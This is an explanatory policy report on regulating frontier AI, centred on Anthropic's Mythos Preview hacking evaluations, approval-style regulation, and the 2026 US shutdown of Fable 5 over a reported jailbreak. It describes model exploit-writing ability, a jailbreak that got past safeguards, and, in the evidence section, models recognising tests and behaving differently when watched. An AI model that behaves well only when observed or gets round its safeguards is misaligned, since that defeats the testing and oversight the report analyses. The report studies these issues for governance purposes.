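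Anthropic's clearest test of this skill used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in 250, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines a malicious web page. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two.

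The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

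The AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This checkpoint captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier version, though with so few attempts the increase could be luck. It also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. No model, including the earlier version, had finished that simulation before, so an assessor relying on the first report would have had outdated information even though the model's name had not changed.

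Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false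 alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

### Benefits, harms and the people exposed

A regulator weighing risks against benefits starts from a product's intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an intended use by restricting its customers to defensive work, much as the FDA approved the SAPIEN heart valve only for patients who could not have open-heart surgery. Anthropic's restriction made the model's benefits easier to estimate.

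The benefits to defenders were substantial but incomplete. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In open-source software, reviewers had checked 1,752 possible flaws that the model rated as serious and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as claimed.

A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. It was still early in the 90 days that the industry normally allows for a fix, and the count missed some fixes, but several maintainers were so short of time that they asked Anthropic to slow down. A regulator estimating the benefit would also have to exclude flaws that older models could have found. The curl case suggests that these might be most of the flaws in well-checked software.

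The same skills would have helped criminals. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found dozens of problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it. When Anthropic announced the model, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

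Most of the people exposed to this danger would never have used the model. Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Unlike a patient offered a heart valve, people whose hospital runs vulnerable software cannot refuse the risk. The harm could also be spread across many smaller attacks. Anthropic puts the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, so a general release that raised it by 2% would add $10 billion a year.

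Restricting access also prevented programmers and scientists from using the model for work unrelated to security. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. The public's loss was smaller than this, because people could still buy access to other good models, and it lasted nine weeks.

### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that general release would bring $10 billion in benefits but might lead to a $1 trillion loss, for example through an attack that shut down banks and power grids in several countries. The expected loss is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its cost, so the two sides balance when

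chance × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

Release breaks even on average if the true chance is 1%. It gains an average of $5 billion if the chance is 0.5% and loses an average of $10 billion if it is 2%.

A regulator would also compare general release with the alternatives. This table is also invented. Its change in the chance of disaster accounts for both new attacks and the flaws that defenders fix.

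| Option | Direct benefit | Change in chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | None | $0 |
| Selected defenders only | $4 billion | Down 0.2 percentage points | Gain of $6 billion |
| General release | $10 billion | Up 2 percentage points | Loss of $10 billion |

With these figures, restricted access is the best option. General release would be better only if it raised the chance of disaster by less than 0.4 percentage points.

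So the answer depends mostly on how much general release would add to the risk, which no test measured. The tests showed what the model could do to a simulated network. To estimate the chance of disaster, a regulator would also have to estimate how many criminals would use the model, how often defenders would stop them, and what the criminals could have done without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommends comparing a model with a suitable base case and leaving a margin of safety.

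In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would therefore have left most of the software flaws it could find to be discovered with another company's model. The main benefit of restricted access was that it gave defenders a head start.

Restricting the release looks like the right decision for April. The jump in exploit-writing ability was real, most of the flaws were still unpatched, and selected defenders could get much of the security benefit. The later decision to sell generally is harder to assess. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Fable 5 went on sale a week later. A regulator would have asked for evidence that the new safeguards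 worked.

A slow regulator could also have made things worse. If its review had taken the FDA's standard 180 days from 7 April, defenders would have waited until October. When rivals are about to catch up, delay allows attacks that defenders could have prevented. Anthropic decided faster, but it was judging its own product. It describes its safety policy as partly a way to make sure that its models' benefits exceed their costs, which is the same test the FDA applies to other companies' products.

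### What a run of clean tests can establish

Suppose a developer tests its safeguards with requests for help in a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. The *rule of three* gives a limit on how often it might still fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. With 95% confidence, then,

failure rate < 3 / number of clean trials

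About 300 clean trials are enough to put the rate below 1%, and it takes 3,000 to put it below 0.1%.

This 1% is a rate per request, whereas the 1% in the break-even calculation is the chance of a disaster over the model's whole time on sale. If attackers made a million requests and any failure could cause the disaster, the failure rate would have to be below one in 100 million to keep the total chance under 1%. Showing that would take about 300 million trials without a failure. Most failures would be far less harmful, so the real requirement is less strict, but a regulator would need evidence of how much less.

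The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, the 250 attempts mostly led to the same two flaws, so they revealed much less about the range of flaws the model could exploit than 250 unrelated attempts would have. Similarly, 300 rewordings of one request might amount to little more than a single test of the safeguard. Real attackers also do not pick requests at random. They keep trying until one works and then share it.

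### Checks the model could have passed or failed

A conformity assessor would not need to put a value on the benefits or guess how criminals would behave. This table uses published evidence to check Mythos Preview, as it stood in April, against some plausible requirements, though no law imposed them in this form.

| Requirement | Result | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests for dangerous abilities | Pass | Tests that are too easy |
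| Outsiders test the model before release | Pass | Changes in later versions |
| The developer follows its own safety policy | Pass, by its own account | Dangers that the policy leaves out |
| The developer vets its customers | Pass | A stolen account or a dishonest employee |
| The model cannot capture a simulated company network | Fail | Whether real defenders would stop it |
| The developer blocks requests for exploits | Fail | Whether the customer has a good reason to ask |

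Some tests were already too easy for the model. Anthropic ran it ten times on each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and it solved every challenge every time. A perfect score shows that the model is at least that capable, but not whether it could solve harder challenges. Anthropic considered the benchmark no longer informative, although an assessor using an old checklist might still have required it.

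The two failures are more of a problem, because they would have kept the model from defenders too. Anthropic monitored its partners' requests but chose not to block them, since people who protect software need to write exploits to find out whether a flaw is real. A better requirement would let a developer sell a model that can capture the network, but only to vetted customers. That rule would have led to roughly the decision Anthropic made. But someone would have had to write it before April, and Anthropic's own policy, revised in February, did not require it to hold this model back.

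### Where approval fits frontier AI badly

A regulator with the power to approve or refuse models would have had more options for responding to an unexpected danger. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether such a system could work. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, and the paper compares frontier AI with the conditions that made that regulation workable.

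One such condition is that the product stays the same. A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. But a customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and it is unclear which changes should count as a new product. Test results and incident reports from one version may not apply to another. The UK institute's two sets of results for Mythos Preview show that even the developer's own changes can affect how a model performs in tests.

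Approval before sale can also come too late. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf and harms few people, whereas someone could steal and use an unreleased model. They therefore ask whether regulators should have to approve large training runs too. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a rule about sales would not have covered that period.

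Carpenter and Ezell's deeper worry is about unknown harms. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have good methods for estimating how often. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with frontier AI, or reliable probabilities for many of the harms already listed. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Hacking is an easier case than most because testers knew what to look for and could measure the model's skill, but they still could not estimate the damage.

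Harm from AI can also spread across borders. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, but an exploit that a model writes in one country will work on the same software everywhere. One country with lax rules could undermine approval in all the others, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicine. Enforcement would be difficult even within one country. Large training runs use so much computing power that data-centre owners could notice them, but a small laboratory that modifies an existing model might go unnoticed.

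Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Promises of later evidence would be a poor substitute for good evidence at the start. They cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised.

### Why a version of approval might still work

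Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless think a version of approval is plausible, because regulators can learn. The US drug law of 1906 let the government act only after a drug was on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, and the science of clinical trials developed alongside these requirements. AI regulators could start with registration and reporting, and use what they learn to design better tests.

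A regulator's power to refuse a product also changes how companies behave. The regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would collect on its own, and a company that will need approval for its next product has a reason to be honest about the current one. Frontier developers release new models often, so their incentive to be honest could be strong.

Carpenter (2024) adds in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If so, trying out an AI rule is worth more, because a government can keep it if it works and drop it if it doesn't. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the weakness of learning by trial and error is that the world might not recover from the worst accidents.

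*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, argues that FDA methods translate most directly to particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and works. For the underlying models, it suggests looking at how regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. Mythos Preview supports this only in part. Its hacking ability belonged to the model itself, so reviewing one application at a time would not have dealt with it. But Anthropic made the model much more like an application by limiting it to defensive security.

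AI Now also wants regulators to examine a product's benefits as carefully as its dangers, instead of assuming that AI is useful. Project Glasswing produced evidence of benefit, but most of it came from Anthropic and its partners, and no one compared Mythos Preview with older models on the same budget. AI Now's strongest point is that companies cooperate most when they need permission to sell, and that the FDA's influence drops sharply afterwards.

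Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a more detailed scheme that would cover only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before releasing the model. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) cites Salvador's work as showing how aircraft certification could map onto frontier AI. The US aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the factory that will make copies of it.

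Approval before training would cover the period when a model exists but is not on sale, but it might not have caught the danger from Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues explain that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack, and that its hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Reviewers of the training plan would have seen an ordinary attempt to build a better model. Approval before release would have been more useful because the test results existed by then.

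Critics think requiring approval would do more harm than the risks it is meant to prevent. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who say licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" would lead to "technological stagnation". AI Now concedes that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition and that its dependence on industry fees gives companies influence over it. A nine-week delay for one unusually dangerous model is hardly stagnation. But a six-month review of every new version would be a serious burden, especially on the many uses that have nothing to do with hacking or weapons, so the criticism is a good argument for keeping the scope of review narrow.

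Mark and Scher favour approval but see legal obstacles in the United States. Congress would have to pass a new law, because existing agencies lack the authority to require approval. Developers might argue that a ban on releasing a model violates their freedom of speech, though Mark and Scher expect a well-designed system to survive that challenge. They worry more that rulemaking would be too slow. American agencies must follow long procedures when they write rules, and models could have advanced by the time a rule about dangerous capabilities took effect.

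### How reliable the evidence was in 2026

Any approval system would depend on tests, and these became harder to interpret during 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in April that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests. Anthropic was relying more on noisy trends in overall performance and subjective reports from its own staff. It called the model its best aligned so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

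In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi was glad that Anthropic had limited the release but was less confident than the company about the model's alignment. Tests show that a model behaved well in the situations testers created, but they don't show that it will behave well in others.

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low. By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised that rating to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests that had made it less certain.

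Some of the low ratings depended on what the model could not yet do. In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview would give only limited help with new chemical or biological weapons, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment. Such a rating could become invalid after the next large gain in capability. Late in its testing, Anthropic had also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate its models' abilities, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

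A model may also recognise when it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in ordinary use. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings for signs that it recognised tests without mentioning this in its output. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the rule of three no longer gives a limit for ordinary use, however many clean trials a developer runs.

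The problem affects evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. Mythos Preview's capture of the simulated network proved that it had the ability, whether or not it had detected that it was being tested. When a model behaves well or fails at a dangerous task, the cause could be good training, lack of skill, a poorly designed test or awareness that it is being watched. A regulator using the tests available in 2026 would therefore have had stronger grounds for refusing a dangerous model than for approving a safe one.

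## US government reviews of frontier models in 2026

On 6 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the government was considering a process for releasing risky AI models. Companies would release them only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, this would have put the burden of proof on developers, as premarket approval does for makers of heart valves.

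The White House retreated the same day, when its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026)). In early July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026)). By then the government had forced one frontier model off the market for almost three weeks and delayed another.

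### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would harden into a licensing regime and help China catch up. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft. One change cut the government's review period from 90 days to at most 30.

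*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, makes the final decision on whether a model qualifies. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

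All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But this clause covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

The law firm Jones Walker argues that the order lacks "the ability to say no", which it says separates oversight from observation. It also sees the shorter review as a sign that the administration considered the window a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. A more practical argument for 30 days is that fewer models would be under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time with a 90-day window, compared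 with about two with a 30-day window.

### How the government shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, which it gave only to selected defenders, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to bypass Fable's safeguards without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

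On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

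At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

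The government's account comes mostly from anonymous officials. They told Axios that the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reports that the White House was worried about China getting access. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem. Another official said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, so it could make sure national security agencies had strengthened their defences.

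Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and mostly harmless. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic objected that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier models. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process for using that power.

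Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws that, according to Amazon's report, Fable had found. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

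This evidence favours Anthropic on the jailbreak. The company had an interest in the result, but it named the models it had tested, and the government published no technical reply. The government's concern about China is harder to assess, because officials may have had intelligence they could not share.

### Fable's return and the delay to GPT-5.6

The two sides negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

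According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the testers thought this of the old safeguards, the jailbreak was a weak reason for a shutdown. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to lift the controls to Anthropic's security commitments. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for the government's tests.

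Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any new power to require approval.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced similar but milder restrictions. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of approved customers. Officials had to approve access case by case, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after the government had assessed its capabilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The delay of about two weeks was less disruptive than the Fable shutdown because the public did not yet rely on the model.

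### Comparing the shutdown with a device recall

Anthropic called the shutdown a recall, but the decision came about very differently from the recall of DePuy's ASR hip.

| | ASR hip | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High failure rates in patients | A reported way round the safeguards |
| Evidence | National registry data and hospital results | An unpublished report and spoken claims |
| Warning | 17 from the Australian registry over about two years | 90 minutes, according to Anthropic |
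| From first warning to withdrawal | About three years | About one day |
| Appeal | Not needed, since DePuy recalled the hip itself | Private talks with officials |
| Cost to users | Repeat surgery for many | Almost three weeks with weaker models |

The government can act against a model that a company runs on its own servers on weaker evidence than it would need before telling surgeons to remove an implant, because the company can withdraw every copy within hours and restore them just as fast. Anthropic's users could replace the model they lost with an older one the same evening. DePuy, by contrast, kept selling a harmful hip while it argued with the registry.

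The shutdown still caused substantial disruption. Anthropic said the model had been available to hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find flaws in important software. American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for many of its partners, including those abroad.

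The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If a jailbreak made the model dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. A ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to Chinese spying, but Anthropic already blocked foreign adversaries, and the order also covered allies and the company's own staff. The government may have picked export controls mainly because it had no other power that would work by Friday night.

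Under US medical device law, an emergency order can be fast and still allow an appeal. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a maker to stop distributing a device immediately if it finds a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. The FDA must then offer the maker a hearing within ten days. On the same timetable, Anthropic could have had a hearing by 22 June, four days before the first customers regained access to Mythos 5.

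### The framework that nobody outside can read

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August an official said it was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials showed it to representatives of more than ten companies. 高 reports that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may not have been complete.

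*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the policy, that the plan would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The exemption makes some sense for now, because these models are less capable than the best closed ones and a voluntary American review could not bind Chinese developers. But review before release matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The exemption will become much riskier if these models become as capable as Mythos.

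The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it. The government handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Five Democratic senators had already written to the White House to ask for the criteria it used to evaluate models and the grounds for the controls on Anthropic.

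### White House influence over the testers

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with developers. The June order gave the leading role to the NSA and other security agencies instead. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)).

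In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the centre (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026, citing The Information). A month later the Associated Press found that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried in PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

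There is a case for some central control, because 高 writes that in August no single department or official was in charge of AI oversight, and that Cairncross, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were leading the work jointly. But the White House wants American developers to stay ahead of China and has feuded publicly with one of those developers. If White House staff direct the tests and nobody publishes the results, outsiders cannot tell whether a model was held back because of its test scores or politics.

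The administration had asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but by 11 October it had dropped the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph). The institute had published some of the best independent evidence on Mythos Preview. Because the American centre was no longer publishing, an effective ban on the institute's early access would have left the public relying much more on developers' own accounts.

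### Licensing without the FDA's safeguards

Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the government has created "a licensing system in disguise" that may be worse than an FDA for AI. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, also opposes an FDA for AI, but the FDA follows an established process and must base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Londoño adds that a review system set up by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. In the Fable case, the government did neither and gave Anthropic no warning that it might use export controls.

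Londoño also concludes that companies refusing the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't show this, because Anthropic had cooperated. It had let the government test the safeguards and, according to a source close to the company, had told officials about the launch several times without hearing an objection. The case suggests instead that passing the tests gave a developer no assurance that it could keep selling its model. The FDA can also withdraw premarket approval, but the maker knows what it had to prove and what the FDA decided.

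Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox, an email security company. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. The White House shut down Fable less than three weeks later. Trump had already signed the order, but the framework was not due until August, so the shutdown is better evidence of the danger of having no process than of how the finished one works.

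The best defence of the government is that a security threat requires speed and secrecy. If a jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's abilities, criminals could have used it that weekend, and a public explanation would have taught more of them how. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass it, and hides from other countries which attacks worry American officials most. Mistakenly shutting down a model is also less serious than failing to stop an attack, because a shutdown can be reversed.

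This defence justifies the first few days much better than the rest. Officials could have given Anthropic a written account of the jailbreak without making it public, which would have helped the company fix the problem sooner. They could also have published a short explanation once the new classifier was working. And since every model has some jailbreaks, the government needs a rule for which ones are serious enough to act on, or the same argument would justify shutting down any model.

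### A security review at officials' discretion

The American system resembles the FDA's in that the government can keep a product off the market, but it fits neither of the usual models of regulation.

| | FDA premarket approval | EU rules for general-purpose models | US reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | FDA | Developer | Developer on paper, often officials in practice |
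| Published requirements | Yes | Yes, mostly for the process | No |
| Benefits weighed openly | Yes | No | No |
| Power to withdraw | Yes | Yes, after release | Yes, through export controls |

These reviews are not conformity assessment, because a developer cannot check its model against requirements it is not allowed to see. Companies that attended the August meeting know more than the public, but the hacking threshold is classified. The government also has not shown that it practises risk-benefit approval. Officials must have considered benefits to some extent, since they shortened the review window and gave selected defenders Mythos 5 first. But they published no estimate of what users would lose or how much danger a shutdown would prevent. The test that one official described to Axios is whether the government's own defences are ready, so the same model could fail in June and pass in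 August.

The US reviews most closely resemble a discretionary security review, in which officials can block a model under powers written for other purposes and negotiate the terms of its release. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

Some published requirements may come from industry. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the last two, since it consisted of a simple request. Its overall rating would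 therefore depend on how the scale combines the four scores, and the companies that sell the models would have a large say in that.

The government has also moved towards outside checks. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House to undergo independent audits and strengthen their internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Days later, the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

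*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that the developer hires would have much the same conflict of interest as a notified body. A notified body had the essential requirements and harmonised standards to audit against, but if the government keeps its own criteria secret, each auditor may have to rely on the developer's safety policy or make up its own standard.

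## Bills that combine outside audits with a power to block

By late 2026 members of Congress had several proposals for replacing these improvised reviews with a law. Under most of them, outsiders would regularly check a developer's safety work, as in conformity assessment, and the government would keep a power to block models for the gravest risks. None had become law by early December.

### What California already requires

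California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

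SB 53 does not require an outside audit or let the state block a model. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the first draft of the main House bill built on that idea.

### The main proposals

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced models, and developers could not release them without taking part. A developer would have to hand over what the department asked for, including the model's code and parameters, or pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly in the tests.

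Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier and allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The July text is the most detailed of the proposals, though Trahan proposed revisions in November.

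Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the bill would create a *duty of care*, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The bill would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government should have.

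In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations with several options for blocking dangerous models. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft reportedly set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

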